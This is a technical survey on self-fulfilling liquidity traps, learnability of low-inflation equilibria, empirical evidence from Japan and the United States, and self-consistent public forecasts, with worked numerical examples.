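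These results assume perfect foresight. Under uncertainty, a central bank that doesn't follow the Taylor principle after liftoff allows sunspots near the target. Duarte suggests the bank could promise to return to the Taylor principle as soon as a sunspot appears. People would then have to believe a second promise about events that are never supposed to happen.

### Making up for past inflation

Under price-level targeting, the central bank aims at a path for prices themselves. If inflation has been too low, inflation must later be above normal until prices catch up. Holden shows that such a rule can avoid multiple paths, but the result covers only paths that return to the target.

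The running example shows how much depends on that restriction. Suppose the central bank wants prices to rise by 2% a year and sets

nominal rate = the larger of 0 and 4 + price gap,

where the price gap is the percentage by which prices are above their intended path. An announced extra point on the interest rate raises the rate by half a point when it takes effect and has no effect in later years. This satisfies Holden's general condition, so only one path returns to the target.

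But suppose prices start 0.1% below their intended path. The central bank sets the rate at 3.9%, so with a real rate of 2%, people must expect inflation of 1.9%. Prices are then 0.2% below the path a year later, then 0.4%, then 0.8%. By year 6 the gap is 6.4%, and the interest rate reaches zero. From year 7 on, prices fall by 2% a year and the gap widens by four points annually. The bank has promised to make up for low inflation, and the amount it must make up grows every year, but it can't cut the rate any further. If fiscal policy is Ricardian, this path satisfies every equilibrium condition.

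Price-level targeting therefore selects one path only if people are already sure that prices will return to their intended level. Duarte likewise reports that a more sophisticated price-level target, proposed by Gauti Eggertsson and Michael Woodford in 2003, makes the equilibrium locally unique but not globally unique without an additional fiscal commitment.

### What ordinary data can reveal

In all of these proposals, uniqueness depends on what people believe would happen on other paths. If the policy works, the economy never takes those paths, so economists cannot observe how policymakers would respond.

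Cochrane shows that this problem affects even the Taylor rule. In the first section's example of an extra half-point that fades by half each year, inflation falls by 0.5 points and the interest rate by 0.25. With a response of 3 instead of 1.5, inflation would fall by 0.2 points and the rate by 0.1. In both cases, the rate moves by half a point for each point of inflation. This ratio depends only on how slowly the extra amount fades, so an economist comparing the two series cannot use it to infer the response to inflation.

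A response of 0.8, which violates the Taylor principle, is also consistent with the first set of figures. If the extra amount were 0.15 points instead of 0.5, inflation could again fall by 0.5 points and the interest rate by 0.25. Economists observe inflation and the interest rate but not the extra amount, so without further assumptions they cannot tell whether the central bank satisfies the principle.

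Fiscal promises raise the same difficulty. Cochrane notes that one cannot tell from the data whether taxes adjusted after prices changed or prices changed because people foresaw the taxes. Piergallini reports that, in estimates for actual governments, surpluses usually rise with public debt. If governments really were responding to the debt itself, this would rule out global uniqueness. But the same correlation would appear if they responded only to the debt's value at the intended price level and ignored changes in its value caused by unexpected inflation. Such a policy could still leave only one equilibrium.

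Lee and Nomura's spending rule is a partial exception, because the government would also follow it in ordinary recessions whenever the interest rate reached zero. Economists could observe those purchases, but they would still have to assume that the government would spend the same way in a slump caused by pessimism alone.

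## Which path people would learn to expect

The policies in the previous section are meant to make the unwanted paths impossible. Another response is to accept that these paths exist but argue that no economy would follow them. McCallum argued this about exploding inflation, on the grounds that people who revise their forecasts after seeing past outcomes would not learn to expect it. Economists have also applied this criterion, called learnability, to paths along which inflation falls.

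### From forecast to outcome

The forward map starts from this year's inflation and gives the forecast that people must hold. Studying learning requires the reaction map, which starts from a forecast, right or wrong, and gives the inflation that follows. Evans and Honkapohja (2003), in *Policy Interaction, Expectations and the Liquidity Trap*, derive it for a flexible-price economy from the same two equations. The forecast determines the nominal interest rate through the Fisher relation, and inflation must then be at the level where the central bank's rule sets that rate. The reaction map is therefore the inverse of the forward map.

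With the rule and the real rate of 1.8% from Benhabib and colleagues' calibration, the two equations give

1.8 + expected inflation = 6 × exp[0.25 × (inflation − 4.2)].

Solving for inflation gives the reaction map:

inflation = 4.2 + 4 × ln[(1.8 + expected inflation) / 6].

Its fixed points are the two steady states, 4.2% and 0.7%. Its slope is 4 divided by the nominal rate, or 0.67 at the target and 1.6 at the low-inflation steady state. Forecast errors therefore shrink at the target, as in the running example. They grow at the low-inflation steady state, where actual inflation falls by 0.16 points if people expect 0.1 points too little inflation.

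The table shows what happens if people always adopt the latest outcome as their next forecast.

| Round | Forecast (%), start at 1.0% | Forecast (%), start at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1.64 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 1.97 | −1.49 |
| 5 | 2.34 | −7.67 |
| 6 | 2.72 | no outcome |
| 10 | 3.78 | no outcome |
| 15 | 4.14 | no outcome |

Forecasts that start at 1.0% rise to the target, while forecasts that start at 0.5% fall further and further below the low-inflation steady state. By round 5 in the second case, people expect inflation of −7.67%, which requires a nominal rate of about −5.9%. The rule never sets a negative rate, so the model has no outcome for this forecast.

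If people correct only a tenth of their latest error each year, forecasts move in the same directions but more slowly. The gap between the forecast and the steady state shrinks by about 3% a year near the target and grows by about 6% a year near the low-inflation steady state. In this model, only the slope of the reaction map determines the direction. A steady state where the slope is below one is called expectationally stable, or E-stable.

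Under perfect foresight, the same economy moves in the opposite direction. For inflation to be 3% this year on a path to the low-inflation steady state, people must expect it to fall to 2.64% next year, before they have any evidence of the decline. If they expect 3% again, inflation this year is 3.31% instead, which is closer to the target.

Evans and Honkapohja report that McCallum had already concluded from a linearized model that the low-inflation equilibria are not learnable and therefore not very likely. But in the right-hand column of the table, learning leads to a worse outcome than the low-inflation steady state. That column does not show an equilibrium path, because people expect too much inflation in every round. If they noticed this, they would probably change how they forecast inflation, but the model does not allow that.

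Evans and Honkapohja stop the fall by assuming that the central bank switches to a money-supply rule once inflation reaches a floor. If the floor is below the low-inflation steady state, it becomes a third steady state, and people can learn to expect it. In their example, the target is 10%, the low-inflation steady state is 4.8% and the floor is zero. When they simulate this economy with random shocks and people who always adjust their forecasts by a tenth of their latest error, inflation is near the target most of the time but sometimes falls to the floor and later returns. Raising the floor above the low-inflation steady state leaves the target as the only steady state.

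Their result also depends on fiscal policy, how people forecast, and the form of the interest-rate rule. If taxes do not respond enough to public debt, and people forecast inflation from past debt as well as past inflation, the low-inflation steady state becomes learnable. In simulations, however, this happens only when shocks are tiny and the economy starts very close to that steady state. Evans and Honkapohja also cite work by Stefano Eusepi in which the central bank sets interest rates in response to expected inflation and people can learn to follow cycles and sunspots.

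### Why a hard bound needs sticky prices

The smooth rule in this calibration approaches zero without reaching it, so each inflation rate goes with a different interest rate. A rule with a hard bound at zero sets an interest rate of zero over a range of inflation rates, so its forward map has no inverse there. In the running example, with a target of 2%, that range is −0.67% and below. If people expect inflation of −2%, any inflation rate in that range satisfies both the rule and the Fisher relation. If they expect −2.5%, the Fisher relation requires a nominal rate of −0.5%, and no inflation rate satisfies both.

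With sticky prices, output can adjust instead. If people expect inflation of −2.5% and the nominal rate is zero, the real rate is 2.5%, half a percentage point above normal. Households spend less, firms' costs fall and firms cut their prices. The model can therefore produce an outcome even when people expect more deflation than in the trap.

Evans, Guse and Honkapohja (2007), in *Liquidity Traps, Learning and Stagnation*, use a model of this kind, in which people forecast both inflation and consumption. They prove that if price changes cost little enough, the target is learnable but the low-inflation steady state is not. Under learning, the low-inflation steady state is a saddle, so forecasts converge to it only if they start on a single curve. Expectations could jump to such a curve under perfect foresight, but people who learn base their forecasts on past data and would start on it only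 by coincidence. The saddle also creates a region of pessimistic forecasts from which the economy does not return to the target.

In that region, inflation and output keep falling because, near the bound, lower expected inflation raises the real rate, which reduces spending and makes people lower their forecasts again. In one example, the target is 2% and the low-inflation steady state is about −2.5%. Evans and colleagues describe a drop in expected inflation from 2% to 1%, combined with a fall of about 8% in expected consumption, as just enough to start a spiral. Expected inflation of 1% is still far above the low-inflation steady state, so consumption forecasts matter as well as inflation forecasts.

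They propose a floor under inflation, set above the low-inflation steady state. When inflation is about to fall below it, the central bank cuts the interest rate as far as it can, and if that is not enough, the government buys more goods. If a floor of zero is in place before the 8% shock, interest-rate cuts are enough. After an 11% shock, the government also has to spend somewhat more. A floor under output does not always work, because government purchases can keep output up while consumption and inflation continue to fall. Unlike the threats in the previous section, this policy doesn't require people to believe in something they never observe, since they revise their forecasts when they see inflation stop falling.

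*Expectations, Stagnation, and Fiscal Policy* (Evans, Honkapohja and Mitra, 2022) analyses a version with three steady states. People again learn to expect the target steady state only if their expectations start near it, and severe pessimism can trap the economy in stagnation.

These models may exaggerate the danger of spirals. Eo and McClung (2021), in *Determinacy and E-stability with interest rate rules at the zero lower bound*, point out that people in standard learning models do not expect the economy to leave the bound. In their model, spells at the bound begin and end at random, and people account for this in their forecasts. An ordinary inflation target can then be learnable if people expect the spells to be short enough. Price-level targeting almost always gives a unique, learnable equilibrium, as long as people see some chance of leaving the bound. This is consistent with the endless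 slide under price-level targeting in the previous section, because Eo and McClung study uniqueness near the target and assume that each spell ends at random, however far prices have fallen.

### Four equilibria, one of them learnable

Learnability can also help choose between equilibria during a slump of uncertain length. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Johannsen (2018), in *Does the New Keynesian Model Have a Uniqueness Problem?*, study a nonlinear sticky-price model in which the normal real rate temporarily drops to −2% a year. Each quarter, the slump has a 75% chance of continuing. They find four equilibria, since the economy can end up at the target or at the low-inflation steady state, and the slump before either can be mild or deep.

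If the economy returns to the target, inflation initially drops by 1.5 points a quarter in the mild slump and by 6.8 points in the deep one. Consumption drops by about 5% in the mild slump and 17.5% in the deep one. An extra dollar of government purchases raises output by more than two dollars in the mild slump but lowers it in the deep one.

To test for E-stability, Christiano and colleagues calculate how small errors in beliefs affect outcomes. Only the mild slump that ends at the target passes the test. The earlier three-equation slump model gives a similar result. When *p* is 0.7 and the shock is small or absent, each revision multiplies a forecast error by about 1.35 in the solution with a zero interest rate, and shrinks it by almost half in the solution with a positive rate.

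They also simulate learning over time. If people start with forecasts slightly above those of the deep slump, the economy eventually reaches the mild one. If their forecasts start slightly below, inflation and consumption collapse, as in the spirals of Evans, Guse and Honkapohja. So nobody would learn to expect the deep slump, but it marks the level of pessimism beyond which the economy collapses.

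Initial beliefs also explain a disagreement about fiscal policy. Mertens and Ravn found that government spending has little effect even when people are learning. They assumed that higher spending immediately lowers expected inflation and consumption, as it would in the deep slump. Under this assumption, Christiano and colleagues also find that extra spending reduces output for roughly three years, but if spending leaves initial forecasts unchanged, it has a large positive effect.

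They searched numerically, and only for equilibria in which outcomes depend on the current shock and on differences between firms' prices inherited from the past. They acknowledge that other models of learning might give a different result.

### A learning rule that can lead to the trap

*Learning to live in a liquidity trap* (Arifovic, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe, 2018) presents such a model. Prices are sticky, and the normal real rate switches at random between a high and a low value. In the trap, prices fall by about 4% a year and output is 0.5% below normal on average. Each of 300 people has a belief about output and inflation at each value of the real rate. Every quarter, some pairs of people swap parts of their beliefs and some beliefs change at random. People then meet in pairs and adopt whichever of their two beliefs would have predicted past data better.

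The economy first spends 100 quarters in the trap, and then everyone's beliefs are randomly disturbed. In 1,000 simulations of 1,000 quarters each, beliefs move back towards the trap, even if everyone is given the beliefs that go with the target. If the economy spends the first 100 quarters at the target instead, beliefs return to the target. Both equilibria are therefore stable under this form of learning, and history determines which one people expect.

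The result is different because people judge forecasts by their average squared error over the whole record, weighting every quarter equally, whereas in the earlier learning rules they move their current forecast towards the latest outcome. Suppose inflation has been 0.7% for 100 quarters, and everyone then expects 0.5%. Under the calibrated reaction map, inflation falls to 0.36%. If people judged forecasts by that quarter alone, they would prefer 0.4% to 0.5%, and beliefs would move away from the trap. But 0.6% has a lower average error than 0.5% over all 101 quarters, and 0.7% has a lower one still, so people go back to expecting 0.7% and inflation returns to that rate.

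Arifovic and colleagues report that the trap can stop being learnable if people give less weight to older quarters or use only a fixed number of recent ones, at least when their initial beliefs differ as widely as in these simulations.

This evidence comes from simulations, in which a slow departure from the trap would be hard to detect. In the example with the reaction map, suppose beliefs followed the average of the whole record. A small gap between that average and 0.7% would grow in proportion to the record's length raised to the power 0.6, so doubling the record would widen the gap by only about half. Arifovic and colleagues extended their simulations to 2,000 quarters and found no divergence, but random changes in beliefs could hide a drift this slow. Even with this drift, the economy would still be in the trap on any timescale that matters for policy.

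*Social Learning and Monetary Policy at the Effective Lower Bound* (Arifovic, Grimaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a later model in which expectations can move away from the central bank's target and settle on paths where inflation stays low for a long time, even without a long history in the trap. The bank can reduce the harm by announcing its target or its own forecasts.

### When memory fades

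*Determinacy without the Taylor Principle* (Angeletos and Lian, 2022) keeps the assumption that people forecast rationally but changes what they know. In its main model, people learn about every shock that occurs during their lifetime, but knowledge of older shocks fades from one generation to the next. After *t* periods, a share (1 − λ)^*t* of the population still knows about a given shock, where λ is the share of this knowledge lost each period. Standard models set λ to zero.

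Suppose the central bank fixes the interest rate, so the Taylor principle fails, and a sunspot occurs. People who know about it spend more only if they expect others to spend more in the next period, when people will in turn look to the period after that. Let *m* be the share who still know about the sunspot. For illustration, suppose that β is 0.99, that a one-point fall in the real rate would raise spending by 1% if future spending stayed the same, and that each extra 1% of spending adds 0.1 points to inflation. Angeletos and Lian's equations then give

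next period's response = this period's response × (1.99/*m* − 1) / 1.089.

If everyone remembers, *m* is one and the response shrinks by 9% each period. A response of any initial size is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If 1% of the knowledge is lost each period, the response must start growing after five periods, because the people who still know about the sunspot must expect a larger future effect to make up for those who have forgotten. After 69 periods, only half the population remembers and the response must grow by a factor of 2.7 each period, so no response other than zero stays bounded.

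Angeletos and Lian prove that any positive λ, however small, removes all sunspot equilibria from their model, whatever the response to inflation. The remaining equilibrium is the one economists usually select with the Taylor principle. If people can also observe past output and inflation, they could use these figures to coordinate, so the proof then needs other assumptions about what they forget or cannot see exactly. Multiplicity may return if markets or other institutions help people coordinate. The method also requires prices to be somewhat sticky.

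The theorem does not cover the lower bound. Angeletos and Lian use a linear model, consider only bounded paths, and explicitly leave out self-fulfilling liquidity traps. They think it is safe to conjecture that their method gives local determinacy around any steady state, but not necessarily global determinacy. If they are right, fading memory would leave only one path near the target and only one near the low-inflation steady state, but people could still expect either steady state.

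### Choosing a path and proving that it is the only one

Learnability is a criterion for choosing between equilibria, so it cannot show that only one exists. After finding four equilibria, Christiano and colleagues blur this distinction by writing that there is "a unique (interior minimum state variable) rational expectations equilibrium". They show that one of the four is learnable under the rules they consider. The other three still satisfy every equilibrium condition, and a different rule might select one of them.

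Angeletos and Lian prove uniqueness, but for a model with different assumptions about what people know. If nobody forgets, the other equilibria are possible again. To apply the theorem to an actual economy, one would have to show that memory fades in the required way and find a separate reason to exclude paths that the linear model does not cover.

A proof that only one equilibrium exists would make the choice of learning rule less important, though it would not guarantee that people reach it. Without such a proof, the prediction depends on how people form their forecasts. Arifovic and colleagues therefore argue that economists should choose between learning rules by comparing each rule's predictions with real data.

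## Evidence from Japan, the United States and laboratory economies

Japan is the obvious candidate for an economy where inflation was low because people expected it to be. Its policy rate fell below 0.5% in late 1995, and from 1999 to early 2015 its prices fell by nearly 1% a year on average. The United States also kept its policy rate near zero, from December 2008 to the end of 2015, but its inflation was negative in only two quarters. Either pessimism alone or a real shock that reduces demand can leave a central bank stuck at zero, so the interest rate is not enough to identify the cause.

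### Two clusters on one graph

In *Seven Faces of “The Peril”*, Bullard (2010), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, plotted the policy rate against core inflation in Japan and the United States for every month from January 2002 to May 2010. The Japanese points lie at the lower left of the graph, with inflation between −1.5% and 0.5% and interest rates mostly below 0.5%. The American points form a separate cluster to the upper right, with inflation mostly between 1% and 3%.

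Bullard then drew a Fisher line with a real rate of 0.5% and a curved interest-rate rule that crosses it twice. One intersection, at 2.3% inflation and a nominal rate of 2.8%, is near the American cluster. The other, at −0.5% inflation and a nominal rate close to zero, is near the Japanese cluster.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bullard chose the curve to illustrate the theory and did not estimate it. Its formula is

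nominal rate = 0.005015 × exp(2.75 × inflation).

A curve of this kind has two free parameters, so it can pass through almost any two points. This one has a slope of 7.7 at the target, about five times Taylor's response of 1.5, and it prescribes an interest rate of 19% at 3% inflation. The lower intersection also depends on the assumed real rate. If that rate were 2% instead of 0.5%, the intersection would be at about −2% inflation, outside the Japanese cluster.

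The data also begin after Japan had reached near-zero rates, so the graph cannot show how it got there. Bullard did not find the paths computed by Benhabib and colleagues very compelling, because they are volatile and require great foresight. But the argument that people would never learn to expect low inflation did not reassure him, because people in one large economy, Japan, appeared to have done so.

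Bullard worried in 2010 that the United States would follow Japan. American core inflation had just fallen below 1%, and the Federal Reserve was promising to keep rates near zero for an "extended period". People could take this as a promise of higher inflation or as a sign that low rates and low inflation were permanent. During the European debt crisis that spring, investors came to expect a later first rate rise, and their inflation forecasts for the next five and ten years fell by about half a percentage point. Bullard recommended buying government bonds instead of extending the promise. American inflation did not settle below zero in the following years, but this alone does not show whether policy averted the danger or there was none.

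Japan's record also bears on the proposal to rule out the trap through fiscal policy. Bullard pointed out that Japan's public debt was approaching 200% of annual output, with no sign of deflation ending. Japan is an imperfect test, however, because the proposal requires people to believe that the government will never raise taxes to stabilize its debt, and Japanese policymakers were already debating cuts.

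### Which regime was each country in?

Aruoba, Cuba-Borda and Schorfheide (2016), in *Macroeconomic Dynamics Near the ZLB* (zero lower bound), replace the hand-drawn curve with an estimated sticky-price model. The model has ordinary shocks, such as those to productivity, government spending and monetary policy, as well as a sunspot that can take two values. Under one value, inflation fluctuates around the target. Under the other, the economy is in a deflation regime, where usually inflation is negative and the interest rate is zero.

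Aruoba and colleagues estimate most of the parameters from the years before interest rates reached zero, 1984–2007 for the United States and 1981–1994 for Japan. Those years contain no switch to deflation, so they cannot be used to estimate how long each regime tends to last. Aruoba and colleagues instead choose the switching probabilities to match long-run inflation forecasts. The target regime has a 99% chance of continuing from one quarter to the next, and the deflation regime has a 95% chance in the United States and 92% in Japan. These probabilities imply that, before any data are considered, the chance of being in the target regime is 83% for the United States and 89% for Japan.

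A statistical filter then updates this probability each quarter. For example, a probability of 83% corresponds to odds of five to one. If a quarter's data are ten times as likely in the deflation regime, the odds become one to two and the probability falls to 33%. The chance of a switch before the next quarter raises it to 36%.

The result depends on what each regime would normally look like. The table gives the figures for one of the American versions of the model.

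| | Target regime | Deflation regime |
|---|---|---|
| Average inflation (%) | 2.5 | −4.2 |
| Chance of negative inflation (%) | 0.3 | 97.6 |
| Chance of a zero interest rate (%) | almost 0 | 89 |

After 2008, the United States had a zero interest rate and positive inflation, a combination unusual in both regimes. This version can explain it within the target regime only with a drop in productivity growth of about 3.5 standard deviations in late 2008, along with other bad shocks. In one version for Japan, inflation in the deflation regime is usually below −4%, but actual inflation never fell that far. The probabilities therefore compare two imperfect explanations, and a high probability for one does not mean that it fits well.

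Aruoba and colleagues use four versions of the model for each country, which differ in whether the central bank responds to the growth of output or to its level, and in whether the data include consumption. In three of the four American versions, the economy stays in the target regime after 2008. In three of the four Japanese versions, it switches to the deflation regime in the late 1990s.

Aruoba, Cuba-Borda and Schorfheide (2018) then weight the versions of the model by how well each forecasts. Japan switches to the deflation regime in 1999 and is still there when the data end in 2015. The United States stays in the target regime, though with considerable doubt in early 2009. After that, the probability that it is in the target regime falls below one half in only one quarter, at the end of 2011, but drifts back towards one half in 2014. In the abstract of the published article, they call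 the results "somewhat sensitive to the model specification".

The exercise assumes that the second steady state exists, because the estimation allows only rules that satisfy the Taylor principle. It also covers just one of the model's many equilibria, since computing all of them is not feasible. In that equilibrium, the economy switches regime when the sunspot changes. The result for Japan is therefore evidence for a sudden loss of confidence, not for the slowly widening swings that Benhabib and colleagues computed. The model also does not explain why confidence failed in Japan and held in the United States, because nothing in the model determines the sunspot.

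### Pessimism or a lower natural rate

In that model, real shocks are temporary, so a slump that lasts for decades is hard to explain without a sunspot. A rival explanation, secular stagnation, is that the real interest rate that would prevail if prices were flexible (the natural rate) has permanently fallen below zero. If so, even a zero nominal rate may be too high, whatever people believe.

Cuba-Borda and Singh (2023), in *Understanding Persistent ZLB*, compare the two explanations, secular stagnation and the self-fulfilling trap. In the textbook model the natural rate cannot stay negative, because it depends only on how impatient households are. They therefore assume that households also value holding government bonds for their own sake, which lets the natural rate fall below zero permanently. They set this rate at −1.1% a year for secular stagnation and at 0% for the self-fulfilling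 trap. Both versions have steady deflation of 1.06% a year, Japan's average in the data they use, so we cannot tell them apart by average inflation.

They look instead at how inflation and output move together. Suppose firms' desired profit margins rise enough to add one percentage point to inflation if output stayed the same. Under secular stagnation, the nominal interest rate is stuck at zero, so if people expect the higher inflation to last, the real rate falls and households spend more. Output rises, and inflation rises by more than one point. The correlation between inflation and output growth is therefore positive.

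In the self-fulfilling trap, the model does not determine how far inflation rises, because many paths lead to the low-inflation steady state. If people expect a rise of only half a point, output must fall to make up the difference. Inflation is then high when growth is low, as it was in Japan.

The self-fulfilling trap fits the data for 1998–2012 much better than secular stagnation does. The difference is 77 on a standard scale for comparing models, where anything above 10 counts as very strong evidence. To check that this is not merely because the trap model is more flexible, Cuba-Borda and Singh apply the same method to artificial data generated from the secular stagnation model. Secular stagnation then fits better, by 32. In the published version, Cuba-Borda and Singh (2024) report that the trap also fits better over the full 1998–2019 period.

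The result depends on the estimated correlation between the sunspot and the shock to profit margins. This correlation is 0.98, so only about 4% of the sunspot's variation is independent of that shock. The trap therefore fits well because it allows inflation to respond to an ordinary shock in a way that secular stagnation cannot, and people's reactions to irrelevant events contribute very little to the fit. Secular stagnation fits better if Cuba-Borda and Singh do not allow the correlation to be positive. An earlier version, *Understanding Persistent Stagnation* (Cuba-Borda and Singh, 2019), had already found that the result reverses when all such correlations are set to zero.

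This makes the evidence for a self-fulfilling trap indirect. It counts against a secular stagnation model in which inflation and growth must rise together, but another model in which they are negatively correlated might fit Japan just as well without pessimistic expectations. Secular stagnation and the self-fulfilling trap also fit the data about equally well until the early 2000s, so Japanese policymakers could not have told them apart when the difference mattered for policy. In the 2019 version, extra government spending reduces unemployment under secular stagnation but increases it in the self-fulfilling trap.

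### Why was inflation so quiet?

Cochrane (2018), in *Michelson-Morley, Fisher, and Occam*, considers two outcomes that did not occur when interest rates were at zero. Policy is passive at the zero bound, so the standard model predicts a deflationary spiral if people base their forecasts on past inflation, and allows volatile inflation driven by sunspots if they have rational expectations. The title refers to the 1887 physics experiment that failed to detect the ether.

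Cochrane, in *Lessons from the Quiet Zero Lower Bound*, notes that American inflation was stable at the zero bound and "if anything less volatile than before", even as bank reserves at the Federal Reserve grew from $10 billion in August 2008 to $2,759 billion in August 2014. He concludes that this record cleanly refutes the model that predicts a deflationary spiral and "almost as cleanly" refutes the one that predicts sunspot volatility. He prefers a sticky-price model in which fiscal policy selects the path.

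The case against sunspots is the weaker of the two. A model with many bounded paths allows volatile inflation but does not require it, because a path with stable inflation is also a solution. Cochrane's argument is better understood as an objection that such a model predicts too little. If nothing in the model determines which path inflation follows, something else must explain why inflation hardly moved for years.

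Aruoba and colleagues argue that the deep recession in the United States may have caused little deflation because people expected the zero rates to end. Firms in their model consider future costs when setting prices, and they expected costs to rise again as the economy recovered. Monetary policy was also looser than usual. Without this extra stimulus, the interest rate would have been between 0.75% and 1% in the version of the model that they examine most closely.

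Expected recovery is a less convincing explanation for Japan, where rates stayed near zero for far longer. But a spiral could also have been too slow to notice. In the earlier example of learning, where people correct a tenth of their forecast error each year, the gap between their forecast and the low-inflation steady state grows by about 6% a year. A gap of 0.2 percentage points would still be less than half a point after 15 years. Inflation that stays near −1% for that long is therefore consistent with both a stable trap and an unstable one in which people revise forecasts slowly. It is evidence against models in which people react quickly and the economy collapses.

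### Japan leaves zero

Japan had no official inflation target until 2013, when the Bank of Japan adopted one of 2%. Inflation then stayed below 2% every year until 2022, except in 2014, when the government raised the consumption tax. The bank cut its policy rate to −0.1% in 2016. Consumer prices rose by 2.5% in 2022, 3.2% in 2023 and 2.7% in 2024, after energy and other imports became more expensive and the yen weakened. The bank ended its negative rate in March 2024 and had raised the rate to 0.5% by January 2025.

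Inflation therefore rose first, and the interest rate followed two years later. By January 2025, Japan had left the lower cluster on Bullard's graph but had not reached the upper meeting point. With a real rate of 0.5%, inflation of 2.7% corresponds to a nominal rate of 3.2%, far above the rate the bank had set.

This exit contradicts the simplest version of the trap, in which people correctly foresee that low inflation will last forever, but not the sunspot version, in which confidence can return. Aruoba and colleagues use a 92% probability of staying in the deflation regime from one quarter to the next. Under that calibration, Japan's long stay is the surprising fact, because the regime lasts only about three years on average and has about a one in 200 chance of lasting from the start of 1999 to early 2015.

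Permanent secular stagnation has the same difficulty as the permanent trap, because people in Cuba-Borda and Singh's models expect near-zero rates to continue indefinitely under both explanations. A milder version remains possible, in which the natural rate stays negative but people have come to expect 2% inflation. If the natural rate is still −1.1%, steady inflation of 2% implies a nominal rate of 0.9%, so Japan could have positive interest rates without any recovery in the natural rate.

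The theory of learning offers a simple explanation of the exit. A large rise in import prices pushed inflation up, people raised their forecasts, and once these were above the low-inflation steady state they kept rising towards the target. The theory explains the preceding decades less easily, unless people revised their forecasts slowly or gave old data as much weight as new, as in the simulations by Arifovic and colleagues. Japan's exit rules out the permanent versions of both explanations, but it does not show whether pessimism or a low natural rate was the original cause.

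### Traps in the laboratory

Japan's experience is hard to interpret partly because nobody observes the natural rate or the sunspot. In a laboratory economy, the experimenter writes the equations and knows which shocks have occurred. The experimenter can also rerun the same economy under a different policy, which no country can do.

Petersen and Rholes use laboratory economies to test two ways out of a deflationary trap. Permanently raising the inflation target does not raise expected inflation enough, because the central bank has too little credibility. Negative interest rates lead people to spend more, and inflation rises enough for the economies to escape.

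The failure of the higher target is consistent with the theory of multiple steady states. In the running example, raising the target from 2% to 4% leaves the second steady state at −2%, so people who expect prices to fall by 2% a year can still be right. Japan's experience after 2013 was similar, although one country's experience is not enough to establish what would have happened without the new target.

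The success of negative rates is harder to reconcile with perfect foresight. In the flexible-price model, lowering the floor on the interest rate deepens deflation in the second steady state, but negative rates produced inflation in the laboratory. We would expect this if people spend more when loans get cheaper and then revise their forecasts when they see prices rise. Japan's cut to −0.1% was too small to be much of a test of this policy.

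The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people leave a trap than of whether they would enter one unprompted. It also shows the effect of a policy in simple laboratory economies, where participants cannot draw on decades of experience with the central bank.

### What a record near the target leaves open

Cochrane's argument that ordinary data cannot show whether a central bank satisfies the Taylor principle also applies to a country whose inflation has stayed near its target for decades. Galí (2026), in *Rethinking Monetary Policy Rules*, adds that a central bank following the best available policy may even appear to violate the principle.

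Suppose that on the best path the interest rate moves by 0.75 points for each point of inflation. The central bank also promises to add one point to the rate for each point by which inflation exceeds its level on that path. If inflation left the path, the total response would be 1.75, enough to make the path locally unique. As long as inflation stays on the path, the extra term is zero, so an economist who compares interest rates with inflation finds a response of 0.75.

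Without the promise, many paths would stay near the target. If people happened to expect the best one, the data would be exactly the same as with the promise.

Proving that the central bank would keep its promise would establish only local uniqueness, because the lower bound would still allow paths to low inflation. The estimates for the United States indicate which path the country probably followed after 2008, but they cannot rule out that Americans could have come to expect a different one.

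## What a local test shows about a predictor whose forecasts influence events

In the models so far, people form their own expectations, but a predictor may also publish a forecast that people then act on, as pollsters do before an election. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts are bound to fail because people react to them and so change the outcome. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and Herbert Simon's paper on election forecasts from the same year proved that a correct public forecast can exist, but did not prove that there is only one.

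### Why a self-consistent forecast exists

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguish private forecasts, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. Their example is a commodity market where the price depends on what suppliers expect it to be, and therefore on the published forecast. The reaction map *R* gives the price that follows each forecast *P*, and a forecast is self-consistent if *R*(*P*) = *P*.

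Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, present Simon's proof as a drawing exercise. The drawing is a square with forecast turnout (the share of electors who vote) on the horizontal axis and actual turnout on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 100%. A reaction curve shows the actual turnout that each forecast produces, and a forecast is self-consistent where the curve meets the diagonal. If the forecast is 0%, actual turnout cannot be lower, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. If the forecast is 100%, actual turnout cannot be higher, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. A curve drawn between these endpoints without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal, by the same crossing argument that established the second steady state.

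The proof can fail if the curve has a jump. Suppose turnout is 100% when the forecast is below 50% and zero otherwise. No forecast is then correct. But a correct forecast can still exist despite a jump. If turnout is 100% when the forecast is at least 50% and zero otherwise, forecasts of 0% and 100% are both correct. Grunberg and Modigliani accordingly describe bounded variables and continuous reactions as "sufficient, though not necessary", in a passage that Rochberg (1967) reprints in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*.

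Turnout in a real election changes by whole voters, so it is never exactly continuous. A predictor can avoid this problem by forecasting a probability or an expected turnout. The conditions can also fail for less obvious reasons. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

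Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in forecasting social events is private prediction, since a correct public forecast exists whenever a correct private one is possible. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster must know the whole reaction map, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never find a correct forecast. Even a forecaster who knows the map exactly must still choose among forecasts if several would come true.

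### Three correct forecasts for one election

Suppose people are more likely to vote when they expect others to vote, and turnout reacts to the forecast according to

turnout = 1 / (1 + exp(−8 × (forecast − 0.5))).

This curve is S-shaped and crosses the diagonal three times. The table shows what happens at each crossing and what happens if the predictor publishes a forecast one percentage point higher.

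| Self-consistent forecast (%) | Slope of the reaction map | Turnout if the forecast is one point higher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.17 | 2.3 |
| 50.0 | 2 | 52.0 |
| 97.9 | 0.17 | 98.0 |

A local uniqueness test checks whether another self-consistent forecast lies close to a given one. Near 50%, turnout rises by two points for each one-point rise in the forecast, so a forecast of 51% is too low. Near 2.1%, turnout rises by only 0.17 points, so a forecast of 3.1% is too high. In general, a self-consistent forecast is isolated whenever the slope there differs from one, because a small change in the forecast then changes the outcome by a different amount. All three forecasts meet this condition and so pass the test.

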